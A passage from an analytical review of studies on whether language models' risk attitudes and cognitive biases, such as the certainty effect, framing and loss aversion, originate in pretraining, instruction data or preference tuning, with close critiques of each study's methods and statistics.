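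Nobody ranked the answers of Flan-T5 or Mistral Instruct, so preference labels on their outputs can't explain any effect of tuning in these pairs. This is evidence against the strict preference-label explanation, but it doesn't establish the pretraining explanation, because the instruction examples could have introduced the effect.

Comparing the GPT-3 models can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effect of human ratings. The paper treats text-davinci-002 as an instruction-tuned model and attributes the jump from 0.24 to 0.67 to RLHF. But OpenAI had already used human ratings to help select the training data for text-davinci-002, and the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI did not publish the exact differences between its models.

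The size of the jump also depends on the prompt. Adding one unrelated example before the question lowered text-davinci-003's score from 0.67 to 0.43. GPT-4, which was also trained with RLHF, scored 0.20 in that format, so the certainty effect did not grow with each new preference-tuned model. OpenAI never released GPT-4's base version, so we can't compare its scores before and after tuning.

The davinci score may help determine whether Binz and Schulz tested the base model or a tuned one. In their version of the 3,000 and 4,000 problem, making the $3,000 certain lowered the probability that the model chose it from 0.78 to 0.72. That change of −0.06 is closer to the base model's 0.00 than to text-davinci-002's 0.24. This is only weak evidence, because the two teams used different prompts and scored the answers differently.

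### Did tuning create the effect?

The higher scores after tuning have three possible explanations. Tuning may create the certainty effect, reveal one that the base model already had, or merely make the model able to answer.

Being able to answer the questions doesn't by itself produce a certainty effect. A model that understood both problems and compared expected values would choose the $4,000 option each time and score zero. So even if the base models scored near zero because they couldn't handle the question, we couldn't tell from these scores whether the effect in the tuned models came from the pretraining text or the tuning data.

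Davinci may well have been unable to answer properly. In a test of the decoy effect, where adding an inferior third product changes people's choice between the other two, it chose the last option almost every time. Itzhak and colleagues don't report whether it did this with the gambles too. If it did, then because they presented the options in every order, it would have picked the target half the time in both sets of prompts, giving the 0.00 score they found.

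In the earlier nine-to-one example, a pull towards one position shrank the measured effect. Here it could remove the effect, because the bias score counts only which option wins. Correcting for the label doesn't solve this, because a pull towards a position is different from a preference for a label, and davinci's pull in the decoy test remained after the correction.

In the test of belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, the more accurate GPT models were also more biased. This too fits the idea that davinci was not capable of doing the task. The certainty test has no comparable measure of accuracy, such as a choice between two sure amounts.

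Another possibility is that tuning only made the answers more confident. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), a study of questions about causal language, found that the Dolly models, which other developers made by training the Pythia base models on instructions, were more confident than Pythia even when this was not justified. But greater confidence alone can't explain a higher bias score. If tuning strengthens every preference without changing its direction, the model still chooses the same options. To raise the score, tuning has to change some of those choices, for example by weakening a tendency to choose the option in a particular position.

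Another concern is that the researchers used probabilities to read the base models' answers but written answers for the tuned ones. They tried the corrected probabilities on the tuned models in a small experiment and got similar results. It therefore seems unlikely that the tuned models' high scores come only from letting them write, although this doesn't show that the method was fair to the base models.

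In the most informative check, Itzhak and colleagues added a few example choices to the prompt before the gamble, such as whether to prefer a white or a black shirt. These arbitrary examples, drawn from a pool of five, were meant to show the model the format without showing it any attitude to risk. Davinci and T5 still had low scores, but the Mistral base model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral Instruct scored without examples.

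This is good evidence that tuning didn't create the effect from nothing in Mistral. The base model had received no instruction tuning or preference labels, and the example choices between shirts can't teach it to favour a guaranteed $3,000. The examples might have taught it to favour a position, but that would affect the treatment and control prompts equally and cancel out. The most natural interpretation is that the model already had the tendency and the original prompt didn't bring it out.

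Tuning may still have strengthened the tendency, because Mistral Instruct's score also increased with more examples. One base model is weak evidence, particularly because the paper gives no significance test for the rise from 0.03 to 0.31. Mistral's developers have not published its pretraining data, so the effect could have come from chatbot answers or written instructions in that data, or from memorization of the famous problem.

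Davinci and T5 fit the first reading better, because even the examples did not raise their scores much. But they were also older models, and may have needed more help than a few example choices between shirts. The larger of the paper's two Flan-T5 models had a stronger certainty effect, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a larger model could be better at learning from its pretraining text or the instructions, or at understanding the gambles.

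The researchers do not settle where the biases come from. They suggest that the tuning data may have contained similar questions and answers, but they also cite work arguing that tuning mostly brings out behaviour learned in pretraining. Their abstract emphasises the stronger biases after tuning, while they report the Mistral result as an exception in their analysis of examples.

### Newer base and tuned models

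Other researchers still cite the paper mainly for its headline result. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), for example, describes it as showing that instruction tuning can introduce biases the base model lacked. As a general claim about the certainty effect, this is too strong, given how the Mistral base model behaved when given examples. The 2026 paper's review of earlier work also mentions an opposite result, in which intuitive biases found in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

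The closest thing to a replication on a newer pair of models also found a change in the opposite direction. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) report that OLMo 7B's certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 after tuning. They also report that scores could vary between training runs by more than the rise from T5 to Flan-T5.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues include newer base models, but they don't measure the certainty effect. A model could fit a utility function well, or predict people's lottery choices, without switching options when an outcome becomes certain.

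Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, although they tested no base models. They followed OLMo 3 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning, and fitted a version of prospect theory to its choices at each stage. In the 7B Instruct model, the exponent of the value function was 0.88 at all three stages, and the probability-weighting parameter was 0.80 after fine-tuning, then 0.81 after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. They found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning on these or the other fitted parameters.

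Fine-tuning on example answers seems to have mattered more. The fine-tuned Instruct model started from the fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B Think, a model trained to reason before answering. The exponent was 1.27 for the fine-tuned Think model and 0.88 for the fine-tuned Instruct model. This difference is much larger than any between the later stages of either model. Ge and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning may be the main reason the two kinds of model choose differently.

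These results are only indirect evidence about the certainty effect. The experiment used three pairs of gambles, each in a gain and a loss version. Only one pair had a certain option ($3,500, against an 80 per cent chance of $5,000), and there was no matching problem with both probabilities scaled down. The researchers advise caution about the fitted parameters. The DPO result also provides little evidence about human labels, because the developers of OLMo 3 built its preference pairs largely without asking people to compare answers.

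## Swapping instruction data between pretrained models

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows how its biases changed, but other instruction data might have changed them differently. Itzhak and colleagues tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by finetuning two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets. If the instruction data cause the biases, models finetuned on the same dataset should end up with similar ones, but if pretraining causes them, copies of the same pretrained model should have similar biases whichever dataset they get.

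The researchers conclude that pretraining is the main source. Their study is probably the most direct causal test of that explanation, but its results for risk and losses are much more mixed than the conclusion suggests.

### Two models, two datasets and 32 biases

Itzhak and colleagues trained two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu-2. Flan consists of single instructions with answers, while Tulu-2 consists mainly of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's developers had used Flan to make Flan-T5, and OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2 for their own tuned version. The researchers produced 12 models by training each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which determine the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters being trained.

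They chose these two models because ordinary tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. The certainty score, for example, had fallen from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo and risen from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5. Swapping the instruction data can show whether the direction depends on the model or the data.

Full training would have been expensive, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method also used for Centaur that trains only small added components, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They confirmed that the new models achieved at least 85 per cent of the original tuned models' improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

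Two of the 32 biases, the certainty effect and belief bias, came from the group's earlier study. The other 30 came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which presents its tests as decisions for managers. Each bias has 200 scenarios in five variants, or 1,000 pairs of prompts. The model answers on a seven-point scale or in steps of 10 per cent, and the bias score is the difference between its two answers divided by the larger one. If the biasing prompt moves an answer from 3 to 6 in the expected direction, the score is (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5. A move from 1 to 2 also scores 0.5, so equal scores can reflect changes of different sizes.

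Itzhak and colleagues use "observed bias" for what these scores measure and "latent bias" for the internal patterns of behaviour that a model acquired in pretraining. In their account, tuning and chance affect how strongly the latent bias shows in the answers. A base model could therefore have a latent bias and still score zero, perhaps because it can't handle the question format.

This is plausible, but they never measure the latent bias, and they assume that the random seed changes only the observed bias. The swap can only show whether the observed scores depend more on the pretrained model or on the instruction data. It can't confirm that the latent bias comes from pretraining, because their definition already places it there.

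### How much the random seed matters

For some biases, the random seed made a large difference. The three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, which differed only in their seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias.

In the published scores, the standard deviation across seeds, averaged over all 32 biases, is about 0.10 for OLMo with Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 with Flan. The average absolute scores are only about 0.11 and 0.09, respectively. For a typical bias, the noise is therefore roughly as large as the bias itself, and a single training run is a poor predictor of the next run's score.

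Averaging the three runs brings them closer to the original models' scores. The averages correlated at 0.49 with the scores of OLMo's original tuned version and at 0.59 with those of Flan-T5, which correspond to about a quarter and a third of the variation in those scores. Some of the pattern clearly persists when the seed and training method change, but much of it doesn't, which matters for the individual biases below.

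### Do the models group by pretraining or by data?

Itzhak and colleagues compared models' overall patterns of bias by representing each model as a bias vector, a list of its 32 scores. Models with similar scores have vectors that are close together, but a large difference on even one bias moves the vectors apart.

They then grouped the models in two ways, by pretrained model and by instruction dataset, and used the silhouette score to measure how well each grouping fits. For a single model, let a be its average distance from the other members of its group and b its average distance from the members of the other group. Its silhouette is:

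(b − a) / the larger of a and b

The average over all models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when models are about as near to the other group as to their own. A negative average means that models tend to be nearer to the other group than to the one they were assigned.

| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
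| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by pretrained model fits better in both columns, but its silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Copies of the same pretrained model were on average 1.18 apart, only about 11 per cent closer than copies of different ones, which were 1.33 apart. Copies that shared a dataset were about 4 per cent closer than copies that did not.

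To test for significance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times and checked whether the real grouping scored higher than at least 95 per cent of the shuffles. With one score per bias, only the grouping by pretrained model passed. With the more detailed vectors, which contain 6,000 scenario scores, both groupings passed. Instruction data therefore also had a detectable effect, about half as large as the pretrained model's by this measure.

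The shuffling treats every model as an independent case, although the three copies in each combination differ only by their seed. If we shuffled whole combinations instead, there would be only three ways to divide the four into two pairs, so no result could be significant at the 5 per cent level. The test is good evidence that OLMo and T5 differ in their biases after tuning, but much weaker evidence that pretraining generally matters more than instruction data. Showing that would require more than two pretrained models and two datasets.

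The researchers repeated the comparison on six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Grouping by pretrained model again fitted better than grouping by instruction data, with a silhouette of 0.096 against 0.014. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged, which might have kept the earlier copies closer to their base models, but it can't explain this result because these six models had gone through full training. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, though, so this result can't reach the 5 per cent significance level either.

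### Framing, loss aversion and risk

Most of the 32 biases have nothing to do with risk. They include stereotyping, hindsight bias and the tendency to reject ideas from outside one's own team. A model's overall pattern could follow its pretraining while its risk attitudes came from somewhere else, so the separate scores in the paper's appendix are more informative here than the silhouettes. The first four columns of scores are averages over three seeds, and the last two are the fully tuned originals:

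| Test | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan | Original tuned OLMo | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Risk compensation | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.19 |

The size of the framing effect depends mainly on the pretrained model. All six OLMo copies scored at least 0.32, and none of the six T5 copies scored above 0.29. Changing the instruction dataset barely changed the averages. The gap between the OLMo and T5 averages is larger for framing than for any other bias in the set, so at first this looks like excellent evidence for the pretraining explanation.

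The original Flan-T5 complicates this result. It scored 0.44, slightly more than the original tuned OLMo, whereas the T5 copies that Itzhak and colleagues trained on a reduced Flan averaged 0.11. That difference is nearly as large as the one between OLMo and T5 in the swap. Perhaps T5 needed full training, or more of Flan, before its framing effect appeared. Either way, the strength of the effect depended heavily on how T5 was tuned, even with the same pretrained model and source of instructions.

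The paper gives base-model scores only for the certainty effect and belief bias, so there is also no framing score for either model before tuning. The framing result therefore suggests that something in OLMo's pretraining made a framing effect more likely after tuning, but it doesn't show that the base model already had one. A framing effect also doesn't have to involve risk. The paper's example is a treatment described as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent mortality rate, which doesn't offer a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.

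Loss aversion shows the opposite pattern and varies with the instruction data. Both pretrained models averaged just under 0.2 after training on Tulu-2 and slightly below zero after training on Flan. Every Tulu-2 copy scored higher than every Flan copy, although the lowest Tulu-2 score (0.02) was close to the highest Flan score (0.01). If this result is right, the difference came from the example answers in the instruction data, not from the pretraining text or preference labels.

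Again the original models don't fit. OLMo's original tuned version also learned from Tulu-2, but it scored −0.02.

The loss-aversion test is also flawed. Malberg and colleagues offer a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with an even chance of winning more than twice that amount or losing the same amount. They describe the gamble as better on average, but this is true only if the possible win is more than three times the sure gain. If the choice is between a sure $100 and an even chance of winning $250 or losing $100, the gamble is worth $75 on average, so a model that maximised expected value would take the sure $100 and look loss-averse.

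Even with a larger prize, ordinary risk aversion or the certainty effect could make a model prefer the sure amount. A better test would add $100 to every outcome, so the gamble could no longer lose money. A model that took the sure amount only in the original version would be responding to the possible loss.

Another reason for doubt is that OLMo with Tulu-2 showed the reverse of the endowment effect, scoring −0.55. The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Psychologists often explain it by loss aversion, so a model that gave losses extra weight in general would be expected to show it.

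Itzhak and colleagues report that the certainty effect stayed negative in most OLMo copies and positive in most T5 copies after the swap. The signs support this, but several scores are close to zero. For a test with 1,000 questions, the researchers treat scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero. The certainty test has fewer questions, so its range should be wider. Even with the narrower range, only two of the six OLMo copies are clearly negative, and one is clearly positive at 0.16. Four of the six T5 copies are clearly positive.

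The T5 results therefore give modest support to the pretraining explanation. The base version had a small but significant certainty effect, and the tuned copies mostly had effects in the same direction. The OLMo results don't support it, because the base model scored zero and the original tuned version had an effect in the opposite direction from people's. The average of 0.00 for the three Tulu-2 copies gives little reason to believe that OLMo had a latent tendency against certainty that tuning brought out, and such a tendency would not be human-like anyway.

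The risk-compensation scores are the least informative about risk attitudes. In this test, a manager states the probability of going ahead with a risky option, first without and then with a new safety rule that reduces the danger. Even a very cautious person might reasonably be more willing to go ahead when the danger is smaller, so a positive score isn't a sign of irrationality or a taste for risk. Scores near zero are more puzzling, and may mean that the models took little account of the rule.

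### What differs between two pretrained models

Even if the overall grouping by pretrained model holds, it doesn't show that the training text is the cause, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and training objective. T5 learned by filling in gaps in text, while OLMo learned by predicting the next token. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to a long question with seven answer options.

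Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are more alike, since both are next-token predictors of about the same size. Grouping their tuned versions by pretraining fits better than grouping them by instruction data, which makes it less likely that architecture explains everything. The cleanest experiment would train one architecture on two collections of text and tune both versions on the same instructions. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but rejected it as too expensive.

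The results suggest that a tuned model's biases depend partly on which pretrained model it came from. In these experiments, the choice of pretrained model mattered more, on average, than the choice between two instruction datasets. The project page makes stronger claims, that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" a model's pattern of biases and that tuning doesn't introduce them. The silhouette scores are too low to support the first claim, and the loss-aversion scores are evidence against the second.

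### Why the swap cannot test preference labels

Flan and Tulu-2 are both instruction data, which is the most serious limit for comparing the two explanations. None of the 12 models went through preference tuning, so Itzhak and colleagues never varied preference labels. Even if every silhouette score had been close to 1, the experiment would have shown only that pretraining has a larger effect than instruction data. Preference labels might have a much larger effect than either, or almost none.

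The labels could have had some indirect influence through ShareGPT, because its responses came from ChatGPT, which had been through RLHF. But comparing the Llama 2 and Mistral models can't isolate that influence, since ShareGPT and Tulu-2 differ in many other ways.

Later experiments include preference tuning, but they test for other kinds of bias. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed OLMo 3 7B from its base version through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. They asked it to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. They then put the same question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model strongly favoured one answer and kept to it across the settings, and shallow if the answer changed with the setting.

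| Stage | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% of questions | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later stages | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Deep biases were mostly present from the start, while the number of shallow ones grew at every stage. If risk attitudes follow the same pattern, a test that uses only one wording could make tuning seem to create a bias when much of the increase is only a stronger response to that wording. A liking for monarch butterflies is very different from risk aversion, but the method would be easy to apply to gambles.

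Studies of how models follow hints also give some support to the idea of a latent bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) took questions that a model could answer correctly and added a cue towards a wrong answer. The share of answers that switched rose from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. By itself, this result suggests that instruction data created the bias.

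But Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that most base models follow such cues when the question is in plain text. They traced several of these biases to the same few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another, and found that these heads were already active in pretrained models. Tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, was enough to activate the heads in chat format. This is much better evidence for a latent bias than a grouping of scores, because the researchers located the mechanism and tested its effect. Nobody has done the same for the certainty effect or loss aversion. Gupta and colleagues also found that the final round of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of the cues in almost every comparison.

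In at least one case, preference tuning seems to have introduced a bias. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. With plain-text prompts, the preference was flat from the base model through fine-tuning, then jumped at DPO. The related Think model also went through DPO but stayed near its base value. Its preference pairs ranked the quality of reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs ranked chat answers, so the content of the pairs probably explains the difference. Preferring harmless answers is similar to being cautious, so preference tuning could plausibly affect risk attitudes too. However, OLMo 3's developers built most of their pairs with other models, so the jump is evidence that preference data can introduce a bias, but it is weak evidence about the influence of human raters.

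Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, though they did not test risk either. They trained reward models from the Llama and Gemma families on identical preference data, then had them score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Llama-based reward models tended to score words about personal achievement and freedom higher, while Gemma-based ones tended to favour words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the pretrained versions of the two models.

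The gap narrowed during training, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs in the main experiments. This makes it harder to tell whether a risk attitude comes from pretraining or from the labels, because a reward model that starts from a pretrained network can pass on that network's leanings as if they were the raters'. An assistant could therefore become more cautious during RLHF even if its labellers had no preference for caution.

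## Risk preferences of open models at successive training stages

The swap between OLMo and T5 left out preference tuning. The best way to find out where caution enters would be to give one model the same gambles after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after preference tuning. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Wang and colleagues compared two base models with the finished assistants, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng further trained a model that was already tuned, and Ge and colleagues followed OLMo 3 through the later stages without testing its base version.

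Their results look contradictory, but much of the disagreement comes from what each team used as a starting point and how it measured risk.

### An investor questionnaire

Wang and colleagues gave the models the Grable and Lytton scale, a 13-question questionnaire that financial planners use to judge how much risk a client will tolerate. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash (one point), a 50 per cent chance of $5,000 (two), a 25 per cent chance of $10,000 (three) or a 5 per cent chance of $100,000 (four). The table gives the models' average total scores with neutral instructions. The last two columns come from a separate lottery experiment and show how many of a model's choices the best-fitting utility function predicted.

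| Model | Questionnaire total | Lotteries with different expected values | Lotteries with equal expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.76 | 69.60% | 63.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.64 | 93.88% | 82.98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.92 | 74.86% | 68.56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 22.72 | 82.72% | 68.56% |

Both tuned models scored lower than their base versions, so tuning seems to have made them slightly more cautious. Wang and colleagues describe all these models as risk-neutral because their totals fall in or very near the scale's "average" band of 23 to 28, but that band is average for people, who are mostly risk-averse. In the question about the $1,000, the long shot has the highest expected value ($5,000), so a risk-neutral chooser would take it and earn all four points. If the base models' answers reflected real preferences, an average total would suggest human-like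 caution.

Random answers would also produce a total fairly close to average. Wang and colleagues print the points for only one question, but their results still give a range for the random score. The lowest possible total is 13, one point per question. The highest is at most 52 and must be at least 45 because Qwen2.5 7B Instruct averaged 44.60 when the prompt described a bold investor. If the points within each question are evenly spaced, random answering would average halfway between the lowest and highest totals, or between 29 and 32.5.

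The base models scored one to six points below that. Each average covers about 100 runs (five wordings, 20 runs each), so chance would rarely move it by more than a point. The gap suggests a slight lean towards caution in both base models. However, the printed question lists its options from safest to riskiest, and Wang and colleagues don't report shuffling them. A base model that favours the letter "a" would look cautious on any question with its options in this order.

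The difference between the base and tuned models may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose random answering scores 30, and a base model answers half the questions at random and the other half as its tuned version would. Base Llama would then score 27.8 and base Qwen 26.4, close to their actual scores of 27.76 and 26.92. This account fits less well when the prompt describes a cautious or bold investor. For example, it predicts 36.1 for base Llama with the bold prompt, but the actual score was 31.16. Still, with neutral instructions, a base model could share its tuned version's risk attitude and score higher only because more of its answers are random.

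### Does tuning change the preference or the answers?

*The One-Word Census* (2026) separates these possibilities for a choice unrelated to risk. It compares one-word answers across 105 language models and follows several of them, including OLMo 3.1 32B, from the base version through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The base version of OLMo gave the most common answer among all the models 23 per cent of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, it did so 54 per cent of the time, the largest change between stages.

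Fine-tuning did not change how OLMo ranked popular answers, but it made the model's written answers follow that ranking more often. From the written answers alone, fine-tuning would therefore seem to have created most of the agreement. The researchers also compared the probabilities that OLMo assigned to about six popular answers in each of 96 categories. The base version already ranked the most popular answer first in 68 per cent of the categories, against 17 per cent expected by chance, and the fine-tuned version did so in the same share.

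Risk attitudes could follow the same pattern, with tuning only making models act more consistently on a slight preference for caution they already had. Wang and colleagues can't detect this from written answers, but comparing the probabilities of the two options at each stage would show whether the preference itself had changed.

### Lotteries without losses

For the lottery experiment, Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of lotteries with equal expected values and 10,000 with different ones. A typical choice is between a 60 per cent chance of $500, otherwise $200, and a 30 per cent chance of $1,000, otherwise $50. They drew each lottery's expected value from between $100 and $1,000 and used only positive prizes.

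None of the lotteries therefore contains a loss or a sure amount. The experiment can measure risk aversion among gains, but not loss aversion, the reflection effect, framing or the certainty effect. Wang and colleagues fitted several functions, including the prospect-theory value function. With gains only, its loss multiplier has no effect and the function reduces to a power of the prize. It predicted 50.0 per cent of the Llama base model's choices and 71.7 per cent of the Qwen base model's, almost the same as the 50.8 and 71.0 per cent predicted by a plain power function.

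The Llama base model's 69.60 per cent fit is compatible with a steady, moderate preference. A model that took the safer lottery 70 per cent of the time on every question would have a stable attitude, yet no function could predict more than 70 per cent of its choices. Wang and colleagues instead take the base models' poorer fit as a sign of a more complicated way of deciding.

For Qwen, the best function was one that economists call constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

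u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Here γ measures risk aversion, with zero meaning risk neutrality and higher values meaning more caution. The estimate was 0.66 for the base model and 0.56 for the tuned one. Instead of an even chance of $100 or $200, which has an expected value of $150, the base model would accept as little as about $144 for certain, and the tuned model about $145. On this measure, tuning made no practical difference to Qwen's caution.

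There are two reasons not to rely on these estimates. Wang and colleagues assumed before fitting that γ was positive, so no model could have come out as risk-seeking. The Qwen results may also contain a copying error. The base and tuned models have identical accuracies for six of the seven functions on the lotteries with different expected values, and for four of the seven on the others. Their fitted sensitivity to differences in utility also matches to three decimal places.

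The third reason concerns Llama. The function that best fit its choices was Epstein–Zin, which economists designed for choices spread over time. Llama Instruct's estimated risk aversion was 3.53, with little uncertainty. A chooser with that level of risk aversion would accept about $123 in place of the same $100-or-$200 lottery. The base model's estimate was 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.59. Wang and colleagues seem to have started from an assumed distribution with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so the base model's choices added almost no information to the estimate.

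The fitting procedure also seems to have affected the results. For a single lottery, the Epstein–Zin function ranks options as CRRA does with the same degree of risk aversion, apart from small constants that keep the calculation stable. Yet it predicted 93.88 per cent of Llama Instruct's choices, while CRRA predicted only 55.76 per cent. The gap probably comes from the scale of the utilities or the limits placed on the parameters, since both functions describe the same attitudes to risk.

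Wang and colleagues don't report how often a model chooses the less variable of two lotteries with equal expected values. This measure would have been simpler and more useful than the one they used, because it shows the model's risk attitude directly.

Their comparison also can't show which kind of tuning matters. They describe Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as trained to match human preferences, so the tuned models don't represent instruction tuning alone. The abstract also mentions a separate group of RLHF models, but the only models left for that group are Qwen2.5-Math and a version of Llama distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and neither isolates the effect of human ratings.

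### Preference pairs with a chosen attitude

A later experiment in the same paper is more informative about what preference labels can do. Wang and colleagues picked a utility function, used it to choose between lotteries, and trained copies of the models on those choices. They trained one set with supervised fine-tuning, using the chosen letter as the answer to imitate, and another with DPO, using the chosen letter as the better answer and the other letter as the worse one.

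They did this for six functions, including cautious ones, a risk-seeking one and prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters. For prospect theory they set the reference point at $500, so that smaller prizes counted as losses. The Llama base model learned all six attitudes:

| Target attitude | Agreement after fine-tuning | Agreement after DPO | Highest achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately risk-averse | 80.1% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
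| Risk-seeking | 75.0% | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Prospect theory | 79.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% |

The training also changed the models' scores on the investor questionnaire, which they had not been trained on. The Llama base model's total rose from 27.76 to 30.92 after DPO with risk-seeking labels and fell to 26.14 after DPO with cautious ones. Qwen's total rose from 26.92 to 29.56 with risk-seeking labels and fell to 26.00 with cautious ones.

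This result supports the preference-label explanation, because the effect changed direction with the content of the labels. It also shows that preference pairs can give a base model a risk attitude without prior instruction tuning. But a formula generated these labels, and every pair was about a lottery. Human raters mostly compare ordinary chat answers, and any risk preferences they have would be much less consistent than a formula's.

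The table also gives no evidence that human-like choices were easier for the base model to learn. After DPO, the model came within about two percentage points of the highest achievable agreement for the cautious and risk-seeking functions, but remained more than five points short for prospect theory. If pretraining had prepared the model to value gambles as people do, we might expect the opposite. But prospect theory with a reference point of $500 is a more complicated rule, and that amount did not appear in the prompt.

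Examples in the prompt worked much less well. When Wang and colleagues showed the models up to 40 choices by a chooser with the target attitude, the models did not get better at predicting that chooser's next choice. This is a problem for the idea that a base model infers what sort of person wrote the text so far and continues as that person would, because 40 choices should reveal a good deal about a person's caution. But the far larger Llama base model behind Centaur seemed to benefit from a participant's earlier choices, so the smaller models may have been unable to extract the pattern.

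Qwen also answered a second questionnaire, about activities such as betting a day's income or riding without a helmet. DPO on lotteries changed its answers about money more than its answers about health, ethics and social life. A risk attitude that a model learns from preference pairs may therefore apply mostly to the subject of those pairs.

### A Mistral model that was already tuned

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) extend their earlier paper, which reported that a Mistral model became more cautious about money, from 30 models to 50. They conclude that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes models more risk-averse, and estimate that a 10 per cent increase in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent.

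In the Mistral experiment described in the 2024 version, Ouyang and colleagues tested the model before and after training. They asked each model 180 times whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, with the options in random order. The starting model mostly chose risk-loving. The version trained on harmless answers always chose risk-neutral, and the version trained on helpful answers nearly always did. The version trained on honest answers was split between risk-neutral and risk-averse, and the version trained on all three almost always chose risk-averse.

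OpenPipe made the starting model, *mistral-ft-optimized-1227*, by merging the parameters of four fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, including chat models and a mathematics model. Its preference for risk could have come from any of their tuning data, so it doesn't count against the pretraining explanation. If one of the four had been trained on preference pairs, that training would also have influenced the merged model.

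The training data came from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Each goal had about 60 questions, each with a good answer and a bad one. For example, a request for help with making a bomb might have a refusal as the good answer and instructions as the bad one. These pairs could serve as preference labels because they show which answer is better. But Ouyang and colleagues used OpenPipe's default training method and don't mention any method that compares the two answers, which again suggests ordinary fine-tuning.

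They suggest that the reward function used in training may have favoured safety. That would be a version of the preference-label explanation, but it doesn't fit their experiment if there was no reward function.

Another possibility is that the extra training, not the mixture of goals, made the combined version call itself risk-averse nearly every time. None of the three goals did this alone, but the combined dataset had about 135 training examples, while the others had 45 each. The experiment had no control for the amount of training, such as a version trained on 135 answers about cooking.

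Loss of ability is a less likely cause. On a general reasoning test, the combined model answered 36 per cent of the questions correctly and the starting model 28 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. On new questions about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, the combined model chose the good answer at least 95 per cent of the time, while the starting model did so about half the time, the rate expected by chance.

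The effect on investment also depended on the stakes. When the models had $10 to invest, the combined version invested $5.16 less than the starting model, a reduction equal to 52 per cent of the amount available. With $100 the reduction was 23 per cent, and with $500 it was 25 per cent. If the models had a fixed attitude to proportional risks, the percentage would have been about the same each time.

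Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read companies' earnings calls and predict whether each company would increase its investment. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average prediction was 0.124 for the starting model and 0.001 for the combined one. They describe this as excessive caution, but they scored both "no change" and answers that the call contained no relevant information as zero. The near-zero average could mean that the combined model had mostly stopped making predictions.

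### Mathematical training and expected value

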